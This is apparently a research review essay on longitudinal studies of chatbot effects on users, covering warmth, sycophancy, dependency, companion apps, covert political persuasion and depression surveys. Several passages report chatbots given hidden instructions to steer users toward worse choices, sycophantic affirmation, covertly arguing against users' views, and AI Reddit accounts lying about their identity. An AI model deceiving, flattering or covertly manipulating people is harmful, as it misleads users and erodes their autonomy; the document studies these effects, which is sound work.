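If T is zero, both parts of the conclusion are right. If T is 0.19, perhaps because people learn to get more out of any chatbot, the cold chatbots had no special appeal and people tired of the warm ones twice as fast as the ratings suggest. If T is −0.17, perhaps because people get bored with the study, the warm chatbots lost no appeal. A group that started using its chatbot in week four would show how much of T comes from time passing. A group that chatted every day but rated only the first and last conversations would show how much comes from repeatedly answering the questions.

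The shrinking lead looks like habituation, which has other signs researchers could look for. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, the response recovers at least partly after a break and declines faster when the stimulus comes more often. Kirk and colleagues' participants had weekends off, so if this was habituation, the warm chatbots should have regained a little of their appeal on Mondays. The published analysis fits a straight line through all 20 sessions, so it can't show a weekly rebound.

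### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

People can want something more without enjoying it more. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that this happens in drug addiction because drugs make the brain's system for "wanting" more sensitive in some vulnerable people.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this split. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by separation distress, or how far people agreed each Friday that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Distress was 6.0 points higher with the warm chatbots than with the cold ones. It rose by 1.9 points a week across the trial, and a little faster with the warmer settings (p = 0.045).

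Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. In the first three weeks, the same question had been about a two-day break. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the coming loss rather than a month of growing attachment. The researchers could separate the two effects by ending the trial after one week for a random group and asking them the same question.

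Participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer settings. The researchers also estimated a separate trend for each person. For 45% of participants, both liking and distress rose. For 23%, liking fell while distress rose, which the paper calls a signal of "dependency formation". Warm chatbots produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with cold ones. Warm chatbots combined with emotional topics produced one for every 11, compared with cold chatbots and political topics.

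Because the researchers randomised both warmth and topic, these differences are good evidence of an effect. But "dependency" is a strong word for it, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose ratings barely moved can count as dependent. The trial also didn't measure whether people sought out a chatbot afterwards.

### Comparing one session with a month of them

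The 1,506 people in the trial's one-session group and those in the month-long group all took a goodbye test at the end of their conversations. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money.

After a month, 44% of participants said goodbye to the chatbot, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points compared with 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the one-session group. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "twice as likely", but those odds imply that about 28% of the one-session group said goodbye, so the month-long group was roughly one and a half times as likely to do it. Warmth affected the choice only in the month-long group, and the pattern was irregular. People said goodbye most often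 to moderately warm chatbots, but many also said goodbye to the coldest ones. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbots, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

Warmth also seemed to affect beliefs about AI in general only after repeated sessions. After a month, people with warm chatbots scored 4.9 points higher than people with cold ones on the belief that AI really is conscious. In the one-session group, the difference was 0.9 points and could easily have been due to chance. Similarly, the effect of warmth on people's intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points after a month of sessions and 1.3 points after one session.

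One problem with reading this as an effect of repetition is that the researchers didn't randomise people between one session and a month of them. Each estimate comes from a randomised comparison of warm and cold chatbots, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may respond differently from people who sign up for a single conversation.

Timing also complicates the comparison, because the month-long group answered these questions right after its last session, while the one-session group answered after a month without the chatbot. One session may have shifted people's beliefs, with the shift fading over that month. If it had raised belief by 2.3 points and 40% of that had remained, about as much as in the political experiments, the follow-up would have found the same 0.9 points. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to one session or twenty, then question half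 of each group right after its last session and the other half a month later.

### No benefit to well-being

Before and after the month, participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, social connection, depression and anxiety, and general well-being. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm chatbots did no better than cold ones on either score. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects of warmth over four weeks.

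After a month, people assigned to talk about emotional and personal topics had slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to debate UK policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may have done harm, or the policy debates may have done good. Compared with the one-session group, the policy group was 0.09 standard deviations better off and the emotional group was about the same, which suggests the debates helped. However, that comparison wasn't randomised, and the published confidence interval for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that it probably contains a misprint.

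None of these comparisons can show whether talking to a chatbot for a month is better than not talking to one. That would take a randomised group with no chatbot.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include such a group. They randomly assigned US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Over three weeks, the people with chatbots had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from 16 topics about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All the chatbots used the same GPT-4o model and kept no memory of earlier conversations. The sycophantic one affirmed whatever the person thought. For the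 neutral one, the model removed any affirming language in a second pass.

People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot group also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

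The satisfaction result is a difference between groups over the three weeks, so it doesn't show that satisfaction kept falling. It also doesn't directly compare either chatbot with going without AI, so in principle the neutral chatbot could have raised satisfaction while the sycophantic one had no effect. The group with no chatbot could help settle this for outcomes in the opening and closing surveys. But that group didn't answer the weekly surveys, so it can't show how people's weekly answers would have drifted if they had only answered the surveys.

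People felt slightly more understood by their chatbot as the weeks went on, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic chatbot. People using the neutral chatbot answered the same questions just as often, so repeated questioning alone is unlikely to explain the steeper rise. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that this feeling carried over to the rest of people's lives. Those using the sycophantic chatbot felt no more understood by other humans than the neutral group did, and were no more open to being wrong.

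### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested chatbots with and without memory, and a third that had a summary of the person's answers to a long intake survey. Over the five days, ratings of closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session and ratings of competence and usefulness by about 0.14, with no clear difference between the three chatbots. People also said their conversations were getting deeper and more intimate.

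People with the unpersonalised chatbot changed just as fast, so personalisation wasn't responsible. Akbulut and colleagues think repeated exposure was responsible, but the trial can't confirm this because everyone had the same number of sessions. The change could also be partly due to the topics, which included what makes a relationship healthy, personal boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. If people discussed them in the same order, later conversations may have been more intimate because of the subject.

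People who didn't use AI couldn't have rated how close they felt to a chatbot. A more useful control would be people who had their first conversation on the fifth day, about the fifth topic. If they felt as close to the chatbot as people having their fifth conversation, the earlier conversations would have added nothing to that closeness.

Practice may also change how people use an AI. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion agent called PAIR for 14 days. They used it about as often at the end as at the start, but their opening accounts of what had happened to them got 3.4% shorter each day, which compounds to about 36% by the last day. Their average rating of PAIR's helpfulness still rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Perhaps they learned which details PAIR needed and left out the rest.

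Some of Akbulut and colleagues' results do separate the effects of personalisation from those of time. The number of personal details in people's messages rose in every group, but it rose faster with the chatbot that had memory. After the five days, people were also more willing to say that it is fine to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. This change is harder to interpret because it is a before-and-after comparison, and being asked the same questions twice, or guessing what the study was about, could have contributed.

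### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week.

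The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. Because both groups spent three weeks on a daily task and answered the same surveys, comparing them is a fairer test than looking at a trend within one group. But the trial was small. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. Kirk and colleagues could have detected much smaller effects on well-being, but they compared different kinds of chatbot.

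The groups differed over time only in their desire to talk to someone, have company or get support. On a 5-point scale, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and the word-game group 1.46, with a similar gap on day 14. By day 21, the groups no longer differed significantly. If the study had ended after one or two weeks, the researchers would have reported an effect that the third week didn't confirm. The difference may also have been due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on five measures at up to four times each. Among 18 such comparisons, about one would be statistically significant by chance.

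People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a chatbot affects people's relationships because they see it as humanlike. But nobody assigned people to see Replika that way, so the correlation doesn't establish that doing so caused the effects. In the word-game group, people who attributed more of a mind to the games also said that the games had affected them more (0.33), so part of the Replika correlation may come from some people giving higher ratings to everything.

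Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked people whether they had kept up their assigned activity. In the Replika group, 22% had, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Continued use is a more direct measure of wanting than sadness on a Friday, and these results give no sign that three weeks of assigned use made Replika especially hard to give up. They don't rule out such an effect in people who choose a companion app for themselves.

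### Which outcomes could a first session have predicted?

The next table sorts the main results by how well a single session would have predicted them. "Warm" and "cold" refer to Kirk and colleagues' chatbots. Where a paper gives a starting difference and a rate of change, the later figure is calculated from those two numbers, assuming the rate stays constant.

| A single session … | Outcome | After one session | After repeated sessions |
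|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated it | How much more engaging warm chatbots are than cold ones | 11 points | 4 points |
| Overstated it | How much more likeable the chatbot is when the topic is emotional instead of political | 3.9 points | about 0.1 points |
| Overstated it | How much less people take advice from a chatbot that has their survey answers | 0.39 points | about 0.19 points |
| Missed it | Effect of warmth on belief that AI is conscious | 0.9 points, a month later | 4.9 points |
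| Missed it | Effect of warmth on plans to seek AI companionship | 1.3 points, a month later | 5.8 points |
| Missed it | Emotional health after emotional instead of political topics | no clear difference | 0.06 standard deviations worse |
| Predicted it | Whether warm chatbots seem more helpful | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Predicted it | Whether sycophantic chatbots leave people feeling better supported or understood | yes | yes |
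| Predicted it | Effect of warmth on emotional and social health | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The evidence that first sessions overstate some effects is stronger than the evidence that they miss others, because it all comes from comparing the same randomised groups at the beginning and the end. The evidence for missed effects depends on Kirk and colleagues' separate one-session group, which had different recruits and a month-long wait.

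The weekly surveys, which followed the same people throughout, give better evidence of delayed effects. In the first week, people assigned to emotional topics felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people assigned to political ones, by 4.2 points. By the fourth week, the gap was 9.3 points. The gap in how much they relied on the chatbot grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points. A one-week trial would have found both effects but underestimated them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which describes a 28-day trial with the same design as the OpenAI-MIT one, also reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

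The overstated outcomes are mostly reactions to the conversation itself, which people can judge as soon as it ends. Companies often train chatbots on ratings of this kind, and Kirk and colleagues warn that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. Other outcomes, such as finding dinners with friends less satisfying, can't appear in a single session because they depend on what happens afterward. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest in a separate experiment with 592 people, where one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made people expect to need more effort to be understood by someone close to them (0.18 standard deviations). This matched the direction of the later fall in satisfaction, but it was a prediction about one conversation.

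The trials had conflicting results on whether people feel closer to a chatbot over time. Participants felt closer over the five days of Akbulut and colleagues' trial and more understood over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial the sense of connection and understanding fell every week. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, and liked it less over time. Kirk and colleagues first asked about connection at the end of the first week, so they would have missed an early rise like the one Akbulut and colleagues found. That wouldn't explain why feeling understood was still rising in the third week of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. The trials also used different models and topics, and either could be the reason.

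## Do effects of assigned conversations appear in ordinary use?

In most experiments so far, researchers chose what people would discuss with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, people ask chatbots about recipes, homework and spreadsheets, and may go months without mentioning tax policy. Even a chatbot that is very good at changing minds about tax policy may therefore rarely do so in ordinary use.

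In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, and the other two used an unmodified chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

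The open conversation's effect was therefore about 11 times as large in standard deviations and about 21 times as large in percentage points. The second ratio is rougher because the 1-point figure is rounded and a question with two possible answers only measures whether people switch from one to the other.

The study's abstract doesn't report how often the policy came up, when the researchers measured attitudes, or any margins of error. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations, so the covert effect could easily be zero. But even the top of the covert effect's range, about 0.12, is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

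### How a strong effect shrinks

A persuasive chatbot changes average opinion only if people meet the persuasive content. In the simplest case, where the effects of separate encounters add up and don't fade,

average effect = p × n × b

where p is the share of people who meet the content at all, n is how many times those people meet it, and b is the effect of each encounter. An experiment with one assigned conversation sets p and n to 1, so it measures b. The next table uses invented numbers.

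| | Share who meet it | Encounters each | Effect per encounter | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned conversation | 100% | 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Rare but strong | 5% | 1 | 20 points | 1 point |
| Occasional and weaker | 25% | 2 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Frequent but very weak | 100% | 10 | 0.1 points | 1 point |

The last three rows all match the 1-point result, but they differ in how much covert arguments could shift opinion. If encounters are rare but strong, a chatbot that steered every user towards the policy once could move average opinion by 20 points. If encounters are frequent but very weak, covert arguments hardly work, and there is much less to worry about.

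The chat logs could help tell these cases apart. Until the policy first comes up, the covert chatbot should behave like the unmodified one, so similar people should raise the topic in both groups. Comparing only those people across the two groups would give a fair estimate of the covert arguments' effect on people who encountered them. For example, if 5% of people raised the policy, an average effect of 1 point across everyone would mean an average effect of 20 points on that 5%. Comparing people who raised it often with people who raised it once would be less reliable, because someone who cares a lot about the policy may both mention it more and be harder to persuade.

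### How many people reply to a persuasive chatbot?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, taken from a 1992 book by the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because everyone in them receives the message.

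In their first experiment, a conversation with an AI and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for a policy on college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. To test whether people would start such a conversation, the researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect on people who saw the ad would be 0.04 points.

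Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a video ad. This ranking depends on their assumption that the chatbot would keep its whole effect outside the study while the video would keep only 1%. The 1% was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates of how much of the video's effect would survive if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers couldn't skip. With the median estimate, 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than paid survey participants did.

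Real campaigns have had similar reply rates. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, again about 0.9%. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by 21 points, the average shift among all the people texted would have been about 0.2 points. The true figure was probably much lower, because a reply can be a single hostile word.

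A few people do have long conversations with political texting AI. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells this kind of texting, estimates that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would be 0.5–2% of everyone contacted. He says some people talk to the company's AI "for hours". The company has an interest in making its product sound engaging, but long conversations with a small minority are consistent with a tiny average effect.

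At these reply rates, reach can matter more than persuasiveness. A better model might raise the effect of a conversation from 13 points to 20, which would increase the average effect by about half. Getting 10% of people to talk instead of 1% would multiply the average effect by ten.

### What else differed between the covert and open groups?

The groups in the eight-week experiment differed in timing, secrecy and attention as well as in the amount of persuasion, and nobody knows which group received more of it. A person who used the chatbot for eight weeks but never mentioned the policy received no covert arguments. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a large dose of persuasion did less than a small one.

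Timing probably explains only part of the gap. The researchers may have measured attitudes straight after the open conversation, while covert encounters spread evenly over the eight weeks would have been about four weeks old on average. Around 40% of the effect of one political conversation lasts a month, so the covert effect might have been about 2.5 points if measured immediately, still far below the open conversation's 21.

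Hiding that the persuader is an AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the AI was just as persuasive when it claimed to be human as when it said it was an AI. Hiding that the AI is trying to persuade doesn't seem to make much difference either, at least for conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues found that telling people the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect.

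Other experiments show that covert influence can be strong when the topic is the reason for the conversation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people asked an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and 76% to 87% of participants still called them helpful.

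Chatbots can steer shoppers in a similar way. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were "sponsored". When the chatbot tried to persuade them, people chose a sponsored book nearly three times as often.

AI can influence experts too. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data. At several points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured. The specialists followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, only 15% of the specialists mentioned the agent in any answer.

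In all three experiments, every participant encountered the influence, because it concerned the decision they had come to make. This supports the idea that Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had a small effect because it had few opportunities to persuade. However, most people have no settled opinion about a fitness tracker, an unfamiliar e-book or an analytical choice in a new dataset. The covert political chatbot had to argue against a view the person already held, so its arguments may also have had little effect on the people who did encounter them. Assigning a group to one covert conversation about the policy would have shown how much of the difference in effects came from how rarely people encountered the arguments.

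Attention to a policy is harder to separate from secrecy, because every message in an open conversation can be about the policy, while a covert chatbot may only be able to add a sentence or two about it to an answer on something else. If the chatbot argued at greater length, it would have more room for evidence, but its attempt to persuade would be more obvious.

Ordinary chatbots may have even less influence than the covert one, because nobody has told them to argue for a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue a position with models that only discussed the issue. The instructed models were much more persuasive. The uninstructed models' own political leanings had no detectable effect, and the margin of error was small enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had considered important.

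### When people do pay attention

Low reach doesn't mean that the experiments exaggerate the effects of conversations people do have. For their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for humans who could compete with AI at persuasion. They held a tournament in which 1,154 people tried to change strangers' minds over text, then invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance.

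The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the tournament's best performers and 4.6 more than the debaters. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were, and they matched it only when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds.

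The AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, points out that these donations were fractions of a pound, so they may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

AI has also become more persuasive than campaign advertising in studies that assign exposure. In the 2025 experiments, chatbots and ads were about equally persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models and found that a conversation raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. For the minimum wage, the figures were about 14 for a conversation and 6 for a video, although the researchers estimated the video figure from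 an earlier experiment. The acceptance step has therefore changed considerably since Chen and colleagues first proposed their framework.

Some people also seek out arguments, as on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran an experiment there with AI accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the experiment's tactics. Linch reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. The experiment ended early amid criticism of its ethics, but it took place in a real forum that people had chosen to join. The users didn't know they were talking to AI, though they did know that the replies were meant to persuade them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI's persuasive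 effect can persist outside a survey when people want to have the argument, but it has little bearing on people who don't.

### The debate about missing real-world persuasion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found almost none, though some should be visible if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, which found that none of the five operations gained much of an audience.

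The reply rate is the most useful of these findings. The election results are weaker evidence, because an AI-generated video is an ordinary ad and can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Polls are also wrong for many reasons. If AI had moved one voter in a hundred towards the Republicans, a four-point error in the other direction would have hidden that effect.

Simon (2026) makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part because getting someone's attention is so much harder. That is convincing for a campaign, which has to interrupt people, but less so for a company that runs a popular chatbot, since its users start the conversations themselves. The company could wait for the topic to come up or have the chatbot raise it. Velez and colleagues tested the first strategy but not the second.

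The covert chatbot's effect of one percentage point is far less than 21, but *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point, and notes that shifts of that size can matter in close races. The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's potential effect on an election. The study measured attitudes to a policy, not votes, and the chatbot argued against each person's own view, while a campaign would push everyone the same way. If half the public already agreed with the campaign and couldn't be moved further, a 1-point effect on the other half would be half a point overall.

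Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Their result and the campaigns' reply rates support this conclusion for uninvited political persuasion. But the conclusion is about how many people the effect reaches, and the openly persuasive conversation in their own experiment was as powerful as those in the surveys.

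The same arithmetic can also make an assigned trial understate an effect. People who use a chatbot for companionship or personal advice bring up the topic themselves, and they may return to it every day. If a trial assigns five minutes a day to participants who would otherwise choose an hour, they have fewer encounters in the trial than they would in ordinary use.

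## Do heavier users fare worse?

Several studies have compared heavy users of AI with lighter users. In most of them, the heavier users felt slightly worse, but among users of one mental-health chatbot, the heaviest users improved the most. In nearly all of these comparisons, people chose how much to use AI, even when the data came from a randomised trial.

### The minutes in the OpenAI-MIT trial

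Researchers in the OpenAI-MIT trial randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people received a daily prompt on a personal topic, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received one on a practical topic, such as learning to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Participants decided for themselves whether to use ChatGPT for more than the required five minutes a day.

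Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions in the abstract they revised in October 2025. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they socialised less. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less. Phang and colleagues also sorted participants into tenths by total time, with about 98 people in each. Longer use was associated with less socialising, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more "problematic use". The changes were statistically significant in the highest tenths.

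Those results are observational, because nobody assigned the extra minutes. Suppose chatting has no effect on loneliness, and half the participants have a bad month because of illness or a break-up. A bad month adds 2 minutes of chatting a day and 10 points of loneliness. People also chat 2 minutes a day longer with the voice version than with text.

| | Good month | Bad month | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
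| Text | 4 minutes, loneliness 40 | 6 minutes, loneliness 50 | 5 minutes, loneliness 45 |
| Voice | 6 minutes, loneliness 40 | 8 minutes, loneliness 50 | 7 minutes, loneliness 45 |

Comparing the group averages correctly shows that voice makes no difference. Within each group, though, every extra minute goes with 5 more points of loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial wouldn't remove this pattern, because the bad month began after the first questionnaire.

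The same example shows why comparing the versions at equal minutes is risky. Among people who chat for 6 minutes, text users score 50 and voice users score 40, so voice seems to protect people. Phang and colleagues reported that voice users in the trial were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users "when controlling for usage duration". People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for longer, so comparing them with text users at equal minutes could explain some of their apparent advantage.

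Some outcomes are also hard to separate from the exposure. A questionnaire on problematic use includes questions about, for example, losing control over how much one chats, so people who chat a lot will tend to score higher whether or not the chatting harms them. Spending less time with friends is a more independent sign of trouble. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so their figures don't include any change in the first few days.

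The 981 people who finished were also only 39% of the 2,539 recruited. Similar numbers finished in each of the nine combinations of version and prompt, at least 99 people in each, which suggests that no combination made people quit at a much higher rate than the others. But anyone who quit because the chatbot upset them is missing from the results.

A much larger study did compare chatbot use with ordinary life. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers assigned half of 12,365 people to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed compared with the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

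If the researchers assigned the halves at random, this is better evidence of harm than any comparison of heavy and light users. It would also be consistent with Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, which found no overall effect but was too small to detect a modest one. A study of 12,365 people could detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the harm may be very small, and Fortune doesn't report its size. The control group had no daily task, so part of the difference could come from spending a month typing about one's personal life, which might have a similar effect with a diary. Comparing one dose with none also can't show whether an hour a day is worse than ten minutes.

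### Depression in a survey of 20,847 adults

Perlis and colleagues measured exposure with a single question about how often people used AI, with seven possible answers from "never" to "multiple times a day". About 10% of the 20,847 respondents used it at least daily. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms.

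After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the gap between daily users and non-users was 1.08 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Before adjustment, 32.0% of people who used AI at least daily scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment, the odds of scoring 10 or more were 1.29 times as high for people who used AI at least daily as for everyone else.

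Perlis and colleagues associate greater AI use with more symptoms, but symptom scores were no higher among people who used AI several times a day than among those who used it once a day. The comparison between these two groups therefore doesn't show a dose-response relationship.

The link was statistically significant among people aged 25 to 64 but not among younger or older adults. This difference may only reflect small samples, because the study included just 214 daily users under 25 and 155 aged 65 or over.

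When the researchers looked at what people used AI for, personal use had a significant link with depression (0.31 points), while work and school use had no significant link. A significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't establish that the two differ. The finding also doesn't show that confiding in a chatbot is harmful, because "personal use" can include things like looking up recipes.

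Employment could also explain some of the contrast. Workers tend to be healthier than the general population, partly because very ill people can't work. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect. Someone too depressed to hold a job can't use AI at work, but can still use it at home. The survey analysis adjusted for income but not for whether people had a job.

The main rival explanation is that depression leads people to use AI more. Perlis and colleagues say their results are "equally consistent" with that, and Lee (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, urges caution in interpreting them. Perlis and colleagues checked whether AI use was just a sign of spending a lot of time online, and the association did not change when they adjusted for social media use. But they had no information on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which could affect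 both AI use and current symptoms.

*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found almost no link between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms (the standardised coefficient was −0.016, where 0 means no association). Students who used AI to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing (0.060), programming (0.057) or companionship (0.039) had slightly more. Companionship had the smallest coefficient of those three, so the study doesn't support a simple split between harmful personal use and harmless work use. The students averaged 4.27 on a five-point frequency scale, which left little room to tell the heaviest users from the rest.

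### Following people for a year

A single survey can't show whether AI use or low mood came first, but researchers can investigate the order by surveying the same people repeatedly. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. They measured exposure by how much people reported using chatbots for social purposes.

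Folk and Dunn found the link in each direction with a different measure of loneliness. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, which they call more stable, the only significant link was from loneliness to later chatbot use. A single question may pick up a real change in mood that a broad scale misses, but its answers also vary more by chance. Since the analysis was exploratory, the finding that loneliness follows chatbot use should be tested again with the measure chosen in advance.

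Two studies of Character.AI show how much the measure of use matters. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used the service. It measured "interaction intensity", meaning how far chatbots had become part of someone's life. The seven questions cover more than time spent each day. One, for example, is about how many chatbots a person feels comfortable discussing private matters with. People who scored higher had higher well-being. Those who said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

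People with smaller social networks were more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot. Their lower well-being could therefore come from having few friends, and they could be using the chatbot in response. The researchers found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between network size and well-being.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, 439 took the second. More intensive use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later (standardised coefficient −0.03, p = 0.51). It had a small indirect link, also −0.03, because people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, when intensive use was linked with lower well-being.

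The two parts add up to −0.06, so someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would be at about the 48th percentile of well-being a year later, instead of the 50th. Even that small difference is hard to interpret, because the indirect part depends on the link between current use and current well-being. Both were measured in the second survey, so either could have caused the other. The only link that clearly runs from earlier use to later well-being, with later use held fixed, was indistinguishable from zero.

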